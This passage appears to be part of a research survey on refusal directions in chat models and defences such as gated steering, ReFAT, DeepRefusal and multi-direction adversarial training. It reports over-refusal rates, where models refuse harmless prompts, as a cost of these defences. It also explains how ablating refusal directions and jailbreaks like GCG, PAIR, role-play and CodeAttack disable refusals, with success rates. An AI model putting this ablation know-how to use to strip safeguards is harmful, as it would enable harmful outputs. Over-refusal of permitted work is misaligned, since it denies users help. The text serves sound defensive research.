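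A simpler remedy for the over-refusal is to steer only when a prompt looks harmful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several such methods. CAST checks a prompt's activations before it applies refusal steering, and SafeSwitch uses a separate safety classifier. AdaSteer uses two directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal, to adjust the strength of steering. AlphaSteer learns steering designed to have almost no effect on harmless inputs.

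In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) measured what the gate contributes in five models. Two of them, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, are transformers, which rely on attention, as most chat models do. The other three bring in earlier information at least partly in other ways: the state-space model Falcon-Mamba 7B, the recurrent model RWKV-6, and Zamba2 7B, a hybrid of attention and state-space layers.

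Their gate is a linear classifier that scores each prompt once. If the score passes a threshold, the system adds a difference-in-means direction throughout the answer. Otherwise the model runs unmodified. On Falcon-Mamba, the researchers compared this with adding the same direction to every prompt:

| Falcon-Mamba 7B | No defence | Steering every prompt | Steering behind a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
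| Attack success, dictated opening | 98% | 5% | 5% |
| Attack success, role-play | 81.5% | 30% | 30% |
| Attack success, fictional framing | 87% | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| Over-refusal on XSTest | 12% | 86% | 12% |

The gate did not change attack success and removed all of the added over-refusal. In the other models, attack success for the dictated opening fell from 98% to 14% in Mistral, from 25% to 0% in Llama, and from 47.5% to 27.5% in RWKV-6. In Zamba2 it fell from 31.7% to between 0% and 5%, depending on where the researchers estimated and applied the direction.

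The over-refusal figures on XSTest are better than they should be because the classifier's training data included prompts of the same kind. On a harder set from OR-Bench, the unmodified model refused 32.5% of harmless prompts, and the classifier wrongly flagged 21%. With the gate, over-refusal rose to 46.3%. This is close to the 46.7% expected if the model's refusals and the classifier's false flags were independent (32.5% plus 21% of the remaining 67.5%).

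Bosco and Srinivasan also replaced the steering with a fixed refusal message whenever the same classifier flagged a prompt. This worked just as well, with the same attack success and 47.5% over-refusal on the OR-Bench prompts. They say that their gate adds no defensive strength of its own. Gating therefore addresses the objection that steering causes over-refusal, but the classifier then provides the protection, so gating is not a reason to steer along several refusal directions.

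On RWKV-6, wrapping harmful prompts in a well-known role-play template reduced the classifier's detection rate from 100% to 0%. The classifier did better on Falcon-Mamba, where it flagged all 100 prompts that the researchers had optimised against the defence, and only 1% of those attacks succeeded.

In one case a second direction did help, though it was not a refusal direction. Under role-play attacks, Falcon-Mamba often opened with a disclaimer and then complied. Bosco and Srinivasan estimated the direction that the role-play template added to the activations, which pointed partly against refusal (cosine similarity −0.30). When they steered a single layer, adding the refusal direction alone cut attack success from 81.5% to 38%, suppressing the role-play direction alone cut it only to 79.5%, and doing both cut it to 17.5%. The same approach was only partly effective against role-play in Mistral,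 and it failed in RWKV-6 and Zamba2.

### Ordinary training and training for redundancy

None of these researchers trained a model to keep refusing after it loses a refusal direction. Ordinary safety training rewards refusals regardless of how the model produces them, so the model can earn the reward with a single control. Coalson and Hong's training method penalises reliance on one direction, and steering experiments on an unmodified model can't show whether that penalty changes how the model refuses.

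Pan and colleagues' comparison of two versions of Llama suggests that the training method matters. They counted how many perpendicular directions were needed to account for most of the change from fine-tuning. After supervised training, the number peaked around layer 20 and fell to one in the final layer. After DPO, it kept rising through the final layer, perhaps because the paired examples led to more varied answers. More directions of change don't necessarily mean more independent ways to refuse. Joad and colleagues caution that fine-tuning can reorganise a model's internal representations, and they don't assume that their findings hold for models trained by substantially different methods.

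## Defences trained against the loss of one direction

Developers can fine-tune a model to refuse harmful requests while they remove a refusal direction from its activations. ReFAT (refusal feature adversarial training) and DeepRefusal both do this with one direction at a time. Both made several open models much harder to jailbreak, and the training takes little compute. In some tests, though, removing a newly estimated direction still stopped the defended model from refusing.

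Both methods assume that jailbreak prompts have roughly the same effect inside the model as ablation. If so, developers can prepare a model for many attacks without generating examples of any of them.

### Evidence that different attacks suppress a shared direction

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, tested this assumption in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They applied GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a fixed set of human-written templates to 400 harmful requests and kept the prompts that worked. For each attack, they then measured how far the wording had moved the average activation:

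shift = (mean activation on attacked prompts) − (mean activation on the same requests, unmodified)

For all four attacks, the shift pointed partly opposite to the refusal direction. The similarity was far higher than for a comparison direction, which the researchers made by splitting their prompts randomly into two groups and subtracting one group's average from the other's. The pattern appeared in every layer except the earliest.

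The shift might still be a side effect of the attacks instead of the reason they worked, so the researchers reversed it. While the model read an attacked prompt, they reset the component along the refusal direction to its average for unmodified harmful requests. In the earlier example with r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), that average was 7.8. If an attack had moved an activation to (2, 1), whose component along r̂ is 2, the reset would move it to (5.48, 5.64). The reset sharply reduced the success of all four attacks in all three models.

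Adding a refusal direction can make a model refuse even harmless requests, so the reset might have blocked the attacks regardless of how they worked. But scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, barely changed with the direction held in place (from 7.24 to 7.07 in Llama), so the models were presumably still answering ordinary questions. However, the results table labels this condition as ablation, so it is somewhat unclear which intervention produced the scores.

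Coalson and Hong found a similar pattern with six attacks, which reduced the activations' similarity to the refusal direction by up to 83%. They also tested a version of Gemma2-9B with additional refusal training. One attack, which scrambles the word order of a request, still succeeded 82% of the time on this model and suppressed the refusal direction by 96%. Restoring the direction reduced the attack's success rate to zero, while adding a random vector of the same size as a control left it at 80%. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports a comparable drop along a harmfulness direction for most of the jailbreak types in its sample.

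*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a harmfulness direction, measured at the last token of the user's instruction, from a refusal direction, measured just after it. In Llama-3.1-8B, successful role-play prompts suppressed the refusal direction but left the harmfulness direction active. PAIR suppressed harmfulness and left refusal active, while CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task, suppressed both. Yu and colleagues measured their direction at the end of the user's turn, so it may mix the two.

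*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) reports more direct counter-evidence. The researchers trained classifiers on activations from nine kinds of attack to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed, then tested them on a tenth kind. Mean accuracy was typically below 70%, and many classifiers did worse than guessing. The researchers conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt. This is a reason to doubt that one direction captures everything that matters about an attack, although a shared refusal direction remains possible, since several features could all weaken it.

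### How ReFAT trains a model

Adversarial training usually takes a lot of compute because, at each step, an algorithm searches for the change to the input or activations that does the most damage. The developer then trains the model to behave well despite that change. Yu and colleagues remove the refusal direction instead of searching for the most damaging change.

To justify this, they compared the direction with 99 random vectors of the same length. They ranked all 100 by how much each one moved the model's preference from a refusal to a compliant answer, and directions from the last few layers ranked near the top. The test is weak because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, 99 random vectors will almost certainly miss the most damaging directions. It shows only that the refusal direction does far more damage than random ones.

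The training loop works as follows:

1. Every four training steps, take 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts from the training data and compute a new difference in means at each layer.
2. With probability 0.5, remove each layer's direction from the activations of the harmful prompts. Otherwise, leave them alone.
3. Train the model to refuse the harmful prompts.
4. Train the model to answer the harmless prompts, with nothing removed.

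If p is the probability of removal and E is an average over training examples, the loss is:

L = −p E[log P(refusal | harmful prompt, direction removed)] − (1 − p) E[log P(refusal | harmful prompt)] − E[log P(helpful answer | harmless prompt)]

Each term is low when the model gives high probability to the desired text. The first term distinguishes ReFAT from ordinary refusal training, and the last discourages the model from refusing everything.

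Yu and colleagues recomputed the directions because fine-tuning changes the activations and could make an early estimate outdated. They removed the directions from roughly the last three quarters of the layers and trained the model for one pass over 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests, plus 150 questions from XSTest. After training, the model runs normally.

When they tested the finished models, they ablated the direction more gently than Arditi and colleagues had. They set the component to its average for harmless prompts rather than to zero, because in Llama-3-8B that average is well away from zero and zeroing the component had degraded the model's answers. In the earlier example, ablation changed (10, 5) to (4, −3). The gentler version adds back 2.8 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives (5.68, −0.76). They left this correction out of the training loop because it slowed training and made little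 difference.

### What ReFAT achieved

The most informative comparison is with a model that had the same training data but no removal. These are the attack success rates for Llama-3-8B, averaged over three judge models:

| Training | No attack | Direction removed | GCG | PAIR | Human-written templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 7.1% |
| Same data, no removal | 4.9% | 50.8% | 28.3% | 29.1% | 7.2% |
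| ReFAT | 7.6% | 10.4% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

Refusal training alone gave almost no protection against the attacks, so nearly all of the improvement came from the removal step. With ReFAT, removing the direction raised the rate of harmful answers by less than three percentage points. On plain harmful requests, ReFAT led to a slightly higher rate of harmful answers than refusal training alone, perhaps because half of ReFAT's refusal training used altered activations.

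The other two models started out weaker and improved by more. ReFAT cut attack success under direction removal from 85.6% to 21.1% in Mistral and from 92.8% to 18.8% in Gemma. Mistral was still fairly easy to attack, with AutoDAN succeeding 28.5% of the time. Two other adversarial training methods did slightly better than ReFAT against GCG on Llama, though neither got attack success under direction removal below 36%.

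Over-refusal hardly changed. Llama answered 97.6% of 100 safe XSTest questions after training, compared with 97.2% before. The training data included other questions from the same test, which made a high score easier to achieve, but the model also refused none of 5,700 general-knowledge questions.

At each step, ordinary fine-tuning runs the model forward once and backward once to compute the gradients. ReFAT adds half a forward pass on average. The researchers count 11 passes of each kind for the two rival methods, and 2,566 forward and six backward passes for a defence that runs GCG throughout training.

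In the example answers, the defended Llama model opened in a friendly, compliant tone after the researchers removed the direction, as the undefended model did, but then declined or explained why the request was harmful. Removing the direction still seems to affect the opening words, while something else produces the refusal. Yu and colleagues did not investigate what that is.

Some GCG prompts still drew harmful answers from the defended Llama by pushing it to answer in another language, such as Italian, or in a colloquial dialect of English. The researchers had computed the refusal direction from standard English instructions, and they suggest using a more varied set. They print only two examples and don't say how common such failures were.

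Other researchers have had mixed success with ReFAT. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) lists it among the trained defences that preserved refusal when a difference-in-means direction was removed. Coalson and Hong left it out of their comparison of defences because it had no official implementation and they could not reliably reproduce its reported results.

### How DeepRefusal differs

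Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, also train a model to refuse with a direction removed, but they compute the direction only once, before training. They choose one vector with Arditi and colleagues' selection procedure and use it in every layer. They had tried updating the direction during training, but the new estimates were unstable and often could not both trigger refusal when added and suppress it when removed.

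The removal itself is random. For an activation h at a given layer and token position:

h′ = h − Q M (h · r̂) r̂

Q and M are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the direction is removed only if both are 1. Training draws one Q for each layer and one M for each position in that layer. At the researchers' preferred setting of p = 0.5, each activation has a one in four chance of losing the direction. In a model with 32 layers, about 16 layers are untouched on each pass. The researchers apply the same procedure separately to the outputs of attention and the MLP.

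Training therefore exposes the model to many patterns of partial removal, whereas ReFAT removes the direction from a whole block of layers or not at all. Xie and colleagues' loss, as written, also removes the direction on harmless examples, which ReFAT does not do.

DeepRefusal also trains the model to refuse after it has begun a harmful answer, an idea from Qi and colleagues. Some training examples contain a harmful request and the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, followed by a refusal. These examples get a weight of 0.2 in the loss. Training used 2,000 harmful examples, 4,000 ordinary ones and 500 that models tend to refuse by mistake, and took about 45 minutes on one graphics processor.

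### DeepRefusal's results and exceptions

Xie and colleagues report that DeepRefusal cut attack success by about 95% on average. The effect on four of the attacks was:

| Model | Direction removed | CodeAttack | GCG | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 92.5% → 0.2% | 87.1% → 0.2% | 24.0% → 2.0% | 86.8% → 0.4% |
| Llama2-7B | 90.4% → 36.9% | 49.0% → 0.0% | 34.0% → 6.0% | 30.1% → 0.0% |
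| Mistral-7B | not reported | 86.5% → 73.5% | 82.0% → 8.0% | 95.8% → 0.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 78.9% → 0.0% | 89.6% → 0.0% | 46.0% → 0.0% | 17.5% → 0.0% |

The figures for direction removal are not comparable with ReFAT's because Yu and colleagues used different requests and the gentler form of ablation. The undefended Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers 92.5% of the time here and 53.3% of the time in their tests.

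The attack success rates that stand out are 36.9% under direction removal in Llama2-7B and 73.5% under CodeAttack in Mistral-7B. Chua and colleagues found that CodeAttack suppresses both harmfulness and refusal, which may help explain the second result. If the model does not represent a disguised request as harmful, training it to refuse without one direction may not help. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same training nearly eliminated CodeAttack's success in the other three models.

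Training with the refusal direction removed and training on harmful openings protected against different attacks. Llama3-8B trained with removal alone fully withstood direction removal, but prefilling succeeded 83.7% of the time and GCG 50%. With the openings alone, prefilling succeeded only 3% of the time, but direction removal succeeded 77.7% of the time and GCG again 50%. Only the combination reduced GCG's success rate to 2%. This fits poorly with the idea that GCG works mainly by suppressing the refusal direction, since the model trained with removal alone could refuse without that direction but was still easy to attack with GCG.

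Raising the removal probability made Llama3-8B safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. The researchers removed both the original direction and one they had recomputed on the defended model, and measured over-refusal on 200 prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench:

| Removal probability | Attack success, original direction removed | Attack success, recomputed direction removed | Over-refusal |
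|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

When the direction was removed with a probability of 0.5, the model refused more than a quarter of the harmless prompts, and when it was always removed, the model refused almost half. Some of the variation is probably noise, since the main experiment, apparently at the same setting, gave 0.2% under removal rather than 3.3%. Over-refusal also varied by model, at 8.5% in Mistral and 30.5% in Gemma, compared with 33% and 20% after refusal training on the same data.

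General knowledge and mathematics scores changed little, but MT-Bench scores fell in all four models, from 6.89 to 5.94 in Llama3-8B. The description "minimal performance degradation" therefore understates the drop, although ordinary refusal training lowered these scores too.

DeepRefusal did well in other languages. Xie and colleagues tested it on harmful requests from SORRY-Bench in French, Chinese, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam. The defended models gave harmful answers at most 5.9% of the time, compared with up to 57.3% before training. But these were translations of plain requests, which are an easier test than the GCG prompts that defeated ReFAT.

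### Removing other directions from the defended model

A model trained to refuse when one fixed vector is removed might still fail when an attacker removes a different one. The DeepRefusal paper tests this in an appendix, on Llama3-8B, using directions constructed in other ways. One came from a classifier that separates harmful from harmless activations. Two more came from the methods of Wollschläger and colleagues, one perpendicular and one representationally independent.

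Removing these directions gave attack success rates between 46.8% and 90.6% before training, and no more than 1.3% afterwards. This is good evidence that training against the loss of one direction can also protect a model against the loss of several others. It may work because refusal directions are linked in later layers, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, so that removing one during training also weakens the rest.

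Xie and colleagues call these tests multi-directional, but each attack removed only one direction, so the model could still have used any of the others. They also ran the tests only on Llama3-8B, not on Llama2-7B, where the standard attack had already succeeded 36.9% of the time. Coalson and Hong later reached a 37.5% success rate on a Llama3-8B trained with DeepRefusal by using gradients to search for a new direction.

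### Why one fixed direction beat many

If refusal involves several directions, training against a greater variety of them ought to work better. Xie and colleagues tried two ways of doing this with Llama3-8B. In the first, each layer had its own direction. In the second, they recomputed the direction during training, as ReFAT does. Both did much worse than the fixed direction:

| Training | Direction removed | CodeAttack | GCG | Prefilling |
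|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful openings only, no removal | 77.7% | 46.7% | 50.0% | 3.0% |
| One fixed direction | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| A direction for each layer | 77.4% | 6.7% | 68.0% | 0.4% |
| A recomputed direction | 75.8% | 7.5% | 14.0% | 76.2% |

The two variants defended against direction removal no better than training that had no removal step. They did help against CodeAttack, so the step had some effect, but it didn't teach the model to refuse without its refusal direction.

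This is awkward for anyone designing a defence around several directions. The simplest explanation is that many of the vectors in these variants were poor refusal directions. The fixed vector was selected as the best of the candidates from every layer and several token positions, but a difference in means taken at an arbitrary layer, or from a half-trained model, has not been selected in this way. Removing it may leave the model's usual way of refusing intact, in which case training does not push the model to develop another. The instability that Xie and colleagues saw in their updated directions is consistent with this explanation.

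Neither variant removed several directions together. Suppose refusal depends on two directions, x₁ and x₂, and a harmful prompt produces the activation (1, 1) along them. Training removes x₁ at layer 10 and x₂ at layer 20. After layer 10 the activation is (0, 1). The layers in between can use the remaining signal to restore x₁, so removing x₂ at layer 20 leaves (1, 0). Each direction has been removed once, but the model always had at least one of them available. Removing both directions together at each of these layers would leave (0, 0) both times.

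Recomputing the direction has a similar weakness. If training removes x₁ for a while and then switches to x₂, nothing stops the model from using x₁ again. Coalson and Hong make this criticism of single-direction methods in general. So the poor results are evidence about how to choose directions, but they don't show that removing several good ones together would fail.

This comparison needs caution because ReFAT uses recomputed directions specific to each layer, and Yu and colleagues reported that it cut attack success to 10.4% on the same model when the refusal direction was removed. The two groups differed in where and how often they removed the direction and in how much data they used, and any of these differences might explain the disagreement. Training on harmful openings without any removal had protected against prefilling, but the variant with the recomputed direction lost nearly all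 of that protection. Changing the direction shouldn't by itself undo that training, so something else may have gone wrong in that run.

### Rebuilding refusal along a new direction

Neither ReFAT nor DeepRefusal rewards a model for having more than one way to refuse. In the earlier example, removing x₁ during training moves the harmful prompt from (1, 1) to (0, 1), where the model must still refuse. A model that refuses when either entry exceeds 0.8 will do so, but so will a model that ignores x₁ and refuses whenever x₂ exceeds 0.8. The second model also refuses the unaltered prompt, so it satisfies the loss just as well, but an attack on x₂ alone would defeat it.

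A model might therefore respond to the training by rebuilding refusal along one new direction, which an attacker could then find and suppress. This is still a hypothesis, because neither group counted the directions that controlled refusal after training or removed the old and new ones together.

Some of DeepRefusal's results fit the hypothesis well. With a removal probability of 0.3, removing the original direction from Llama3-8B gave an attack success rate of 11.1%, while removing a recomputed direction gave 73.5%. The model had largely stopped depending on the first direction and depended on another instead. In Llama2-7B at the standard setting, the corresponding rates were 0% and 36.9%.

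However, ordinary fine-tuning can also shift a refusal direction. Llama2-7B showed a similar gap (20.7% and 73.3%) after refusal training without removal, so removal may not have caused the shift. In Llama3-8B and Gemma-7B, removing the recomputed direction had almost no effect at the standard setting. Those models may have acquired several ways to refuse, or a single one that a difference in means no longer detects.

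Latent adversarial training, a related defence, offers some indirect support. It perturbs a model's activations in whatever way does the most damage, without singling out a refusal direction. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found that it concentrated refusal in Llama-2-7B, although they had expected it to spread refusal out. Two perpendicular directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the differences between activations on harmful and harmless requests, compared with 54% in the original model. The trained model withstood removal of the original model's refusal direction better than removal of its own. With its own direction removed, it refused 16.9% of harmful requests, while the original model refused 20.4% in the same test.

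Muhamed and colleagues also tested several trained defences, including ReFAT, on Llama-3-8B against an attacker who repeatedly estimates new directions on the defended model. The best defence still had a worst-case attack success rate of 58%. Retraining the model with the newest direction removed might not help, because the model could return to the direction it used before.

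## Training a model to refuse after several directions are removed

Coalson and Hong try to stop a model from going back to its old refusal directions by keeping a list of them. In each round, they find a refusal direction, add it to the list, remove all the directions on the list at once, and train the model to refuse anyway. With ten directions removed, a Llama3-8B trained this way gave harmful answers to only 1% of harmful requests, so it no longer depends on those ten. But tests of the individual directions suggest that it has fewer than ten separate ways to refuse.

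### Fail-open and fail-closed refusal

Engineers call a safety mechanism, such as a firewall, fail-open if it lets traffic through after a fault, and fail-closed if it blocks traffic. Coalson and Hong call a model fail-open if suppressing one part of its refusal mechanism makes it comply with harmful requests, and fail-closed if the remaining parts still make it refuse.

The firewall analogy is a little loose, because a firewall blocks by default while a chat model answers by default. A firewall that cuts the connection doesn't need a second one, but Coalson and Hong have to give the model spare ways to refuse. Their defense is closer to redundancy, and it protects the model only while at least one of the spares still works.

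Their evidence that ordinary models are fail-open comes from removing one direction at a time from four chat models and measuring attack success on plain harmful requests:

| Model | Nothing removed | Difference in means removed | Direction from gradient search removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 1.0% | 66.5% | 63.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 2.5% | 92.0% | 93.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | 2.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
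| Gemma2-9B | 1.5% | 60.0% | 44.0% |

Llama3-8B and Gemma2-2B clearly fit the description. Gemma2-9B fits it less well, since it still gave no harmful answer to 40% of requests after the more damaging of the two removals.

In some newer models, removing a single direction rarely turns refusals into coherent answers. The two largest Qwen3 models Winninger tested still refused nearly everything after the difference-in-means direction was removed. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers. Removing a direction estimated at the end of the prompt turned only 4% of refusals into coherent answers, and removing one estimated at the last token of the reasoning turned none. Removing a direction averaged over the whole reasoning stopped 88% of refusals, but only by making the output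 incoherent.

A better search might find a direction that works on GPT-OSS, so these failures don't prove that it has backups. But Coalson and Hong tested only models without reasoning training, and they say such training may produce different refusal mechanisms. Their claim that current models are fail-open is therefore best read as applying to conventional chat models.

### The training loop

The method starts with a chat model that already refuses harmful requests, and an empty list. Each round goes as follows:

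1. Search the current model for a refusal direction. The search starts from the difference in means and improves it with the gradient method of Wollschläger and colleagues.
2. Add the best candidate to the list.
3. Compute a single projection that removes the span of the list, meaning every direction that some combination of the listed vectors can produce.
4. Train the model to refuse harmful requests while this projection acts at every layer and token position.
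5. In the same training steps, hold the model close to the original on harmless requests, with nothing removed.

Coalson and Hong run up to ten rounds, each of which makes one pass over the training data.

For the projection, they put the k listed directions side by side in a matrix and apply a QR decomposition, a standard procedure that replaces the directions with perpendicular unit vectors spanning the same space. These vectors are the columns of a matrix Q, and joint ablation is:

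h′ = h − QQᵀh

Here Qᵀh gives the components of the activation h along the columns of Q. Multiplying by Q turns those components back into a vector, which the formula subtracts from h. With only one direction, this is ordinary ablation.

The loss for a harmful request x with a target refusal y is:

L_safe = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎, listed directions removed)

It is low when the altered model gives high probability to each token yₜ of the refusal, given the tokens before it. For a harmless request, y is an ordinary helpful answer, and the loss compares the current model with the original at each token:

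L_util = Σₜ KL(P_original(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ‖ P_current(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The total loss is the average of L_safe plus λ times the average of L_util, where λ sets how strongly training protects harmless answers.

That protection was necessary. Raising λ from 0 to 2 increased the share of harmless test prompts that Gemma2-2B answered from 40.8% to 94.5%, though it also raised average attack success from 0.1% to 1.8%. Coalson and Hong chose a λ of 1.

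The training data consisted of 5,000 harmful prompts, 4,500 everyday instructions from Alpaca and 200 safe questions from XSTest. Coalson and Hong had the model being trained write its own target answers so that it wouldn't learn another model's style along with the refusals. A keyword filter discarded harmful prompts that the model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. In Gemma2-2B, attack success was 46.8% lower with self-written answers than with a fixed set of answers. Llama2-7B already refused too many safe questions, so Llama3-8B wrote its XSTest answers, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning replaced the comparison with the original model.

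This method trains the model on harmful requests only with the listed directions removed, whereas ReFAT leaves the activations unchanged in about half of its refusal training. L_safe therefore does nothing to preserve those directions while the model learns new ways to refuse. If they faded, the training would merely have moved the model's refusals to other directions, as a single-direction defence might.

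The last step is to choose one of the models that the rounds produced. Coalson and Hong tested each model on 50 separate harmful prompts, both plain and rewritten by every attack except GCG, which takes the most computation. They had prepared these attacks on the original model. They kept the model with the lowest average attack success. This model may come from a round before the tenth, in which case it was never trained with the last directions removed.

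### Why removing directions one after another fails

Applying ordinary ablation to each direction in turn works if the directions are perpendicular, but otherwise each removal can partly undo the one before.

Take two unit vectors, r₁ = (1, 0, 0) and r₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and an activation h = (3, 4, 5). Removing r₁ leaves (0, 4, 5), which has a component of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 along r₂. Removing r₂ then subtracts 3.2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.92, 2.56, 0) and leaves:

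(−1.92, 1.44, 5)

The activation again has a component along r₁, now −1.92, because r₂ points partly along r₁. This component is always −0.48 times the activation's second entry, so it still carries information about the prompt, which later layers could learn to use during training.

Joint ablation avoids the problem. The QR decomposition turns r₁ and r₂ into (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which span the same plane but are perpendicular. QQᵀh is then (3, 4, 0), and subtracting it leaves:

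(0, 0, 5)

Nothing remains along r₁, r₂ or any mixture of them. Removing r₂ before r₁ would also have given (0, 0, 5), but only because the first two entries of this activation happen to lie along r₂.

Repeating the two removals would eventually remove both directions almost completely. A second pass over r₁ and r₂ gives about (−0.69, 0.52, 5), and each further pass shrinks the unwanted part to 36% of its size. John von Neumann showed that alternating two such projections always converges to the projection that removes both directions at once. *Scalable variable selection for two-view learning tasks with projection operators* (2023) restates this result and its extension to any finite number of projections. Convergence can be slow when the directions are similar. The factor of 36% is the square of the cosine similarity between r₁ and r₂, so with a similarity of 0.99 each pass would remove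 only about 2% of what was left.

Researchers who remove other kinds of information from vectors have had the same problem. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) removed gender from word vectors by training a linear classifier to detect it, projecting out the direction the classifier used, and training a new classifier on what remained. They could combine their projections by multiplying them, because each new classifier found a direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

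Coalson and Hong's directions need not be perpendicular. Coalson and Hong discard a candidate only if almost none of it lies outside the span of the directions already on the list, with a cutoff of 0.00001 for a vector of length 1. Each new direction therefore adds something to the span, but it may add very little. For example, a candidate with a cosine similarity of 0.999 to an earlier direction would have about 0.045 of its length outside that direction and could easily pass.

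The projection itself is cheap. In a timing test, removing ten directions took 0.070 milliseconds per call and removing one took 0.059.

### What happens when all ten directions are removed

To see whether keeping earlier directions removed matters, Coalson and Hong trained a second Llama3-8B with only the newest direction removed in each round, so it could reuse any direction from an earlier round. They then tested both models by adding each direction separately on 200 harmless prompts and by removing the directions cumulatively, in order of discovery, on 200 harmful ones.

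| Test on Llama3-8B | Trained with the whole list removed | Trained with only the newest direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that cut harmless answers below 80% when added | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Directions that cut harmless answers below 10% when added | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Attack success with nothing removed | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success with all ten removed | 1% | 97% |

The two models look similar when Coalson and Hong add directions but very different when the directions are removed. In the model trained on one removal at a time, attack success rose steadily as the researchers removed more directions. Its directions behaved like the entries in the earlier sum rule, where each can trigger refusal but all add to one total. Removing all ten left hardly any refusals, so these directions accounted for almost everything the model relied on to refuse.

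The jointly trained model kept refusing at every stage of the removal. This would follow if any one of several directions were enough to cause a refusal, as under the either-or rule. But a single mechanism outside the ten listed directions could explain the low attack success at every stage more simply, even if the listed directions contributed nothing. If the chosen version comes from the tenth round, its training rewarded it for refusing with exactly these ten directions removed, so the 1% attack success shows that it learned this task and can apply it to new prompts. Whatever produces those refusals must lie outside the list, and it would presumably also work when only some of the directions are removed.

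Another of Coalson and Hong's experiments helps test this explanation. They ran a new gradient search on the defended Llama3-8B and removed the direction it found. Attack success on plain harmful requests rose from 0% to 17%. Removing this one direction raised attack success far more than removing all ten on the list, so the training had left an important direction unprotected. But most requests still drew no harmful answer, so the model had other ways to refuse. In the other three models, removing a newly found direction resulted in attack success of at most 1.5%.

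Coalson and Hong removed only the new direction. Removing it together with the ten would be more informative. If attack success stayed near 17%, the model would have other mechanisms for refusing. A sharp rise would mean that the ten directions had kept the model refusing when only the new one was removed.

Removing the whole list also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, though the difference was smaller. In Gemma2-2B, the average success rate across four prompt attacks was 54.8% with no defense and between 1% and 2% with the full method. The one-at-a-time variant's average was about five times the full method's, so it must also have blocked most attacks. This suggests that joint removal matters more against an attacker who can hold directions at zero than against one who can only write prompts.

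The choice of search method mattered less. When Coalson and Hong used the difference in means instead of the gradient search to find the directions in Gemma2-2B, attack success was still only 0.9%, but accuracy on general tests fell by 5.1%. They suggest that removing these cruder directions also disrupts unrelated concepts that overlap with them.

### Redundancy among individual neurons

Training models to refuse after directions are removed also made their refusal harder to disable with an attack that was not used in training. Coalson and Hong identified neurons, the individual units of the network, that mattered for harmful prompts but not for harmless ones, and switched off increasing numbers of them. In three of four original models, attack success reached at least 85% while accuracy on general tests fell by less than 8%. The defended models lost about 19% of their accuracy before attack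 success first passed 85%. For Llama3-8B, attack success reached 88% in the original with a 13% loss of accuracy, but only 78% in the defended version with a loss of nearly 25%. Coalson and Hong measured attack success by matching the opening words of answers, which is less reliable than using a judge model, but they scored both versions the same way. An attacker can still remove refusal by switching off neurons, but the resulting model is less useful.

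A later method, described in *No Single Neuron of Failure* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026), trains for this kind of redundancy directly. It switches off the neurons it estimates contribute most to refusal, 8,000 by default, and trains the model to refuse without them. Each training step also switches off a random 15% of the remaining neurons at each token, so that refusal doesn't come to depend on a new small group. After training, all the neurons are switched back on. Coalson and Hong address the same risk by repeatedly searching for whatever the model has come to rely on, whereas random removal needs no further searches.

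Training Qwen2.5-7B with its most important neurons missing reduced the strongest neuron-removal attack's successes from 279 of 313 harmful requests to 9. After conventional safety training, the attack still succeeded on 245. Training with neurons missing therefore created backups that conventional training largely did not. The experiment removed neurons rather than directions, and an attacker who searches the defended model for the neurons it now relies on may succeed more often.

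### How far attacks suppress the first five directions

Coalson and Hong also measured how strongly the defended Llama3-8B expresses each listed direction without any intervention. They first subtracted each direction's overlap with the earlier ones, then averaged its cosine similarity with the activations over all layers.

Directions 1 to 5 had similarities of 0.07 to 0.08 on harmful prompts, while no direction exceeded 0.03 on harmless prompts. The values are small, but two random vectors in this model's 4,096-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of only about 0.016, positive or negative.

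Jailbreak prompts reduced the similarities as follows:

| Attack | Directions 1 and 2 | Directions 3, 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | down 10–15% | down 10–15% |
| AutoDAN and PAIR | down 53–58% | down 25–45% |

These attacks weakened all five directions, so Coalson and Hong's conclusion that no attack suppresses all the directions simultaneously is too strong. However, none of the five came close to zero, and directions 3 to 5 held up better than the first two against AutoDAN and PAIR. A defender would hope for this pattern, since the later directions remain available when an attack weakens the earlier ones, but it is only a correlation. To show that directions 3 to 5 stop these attacks, someone would have to remove them while the model reads the attacked prompts and check whether it then complies.

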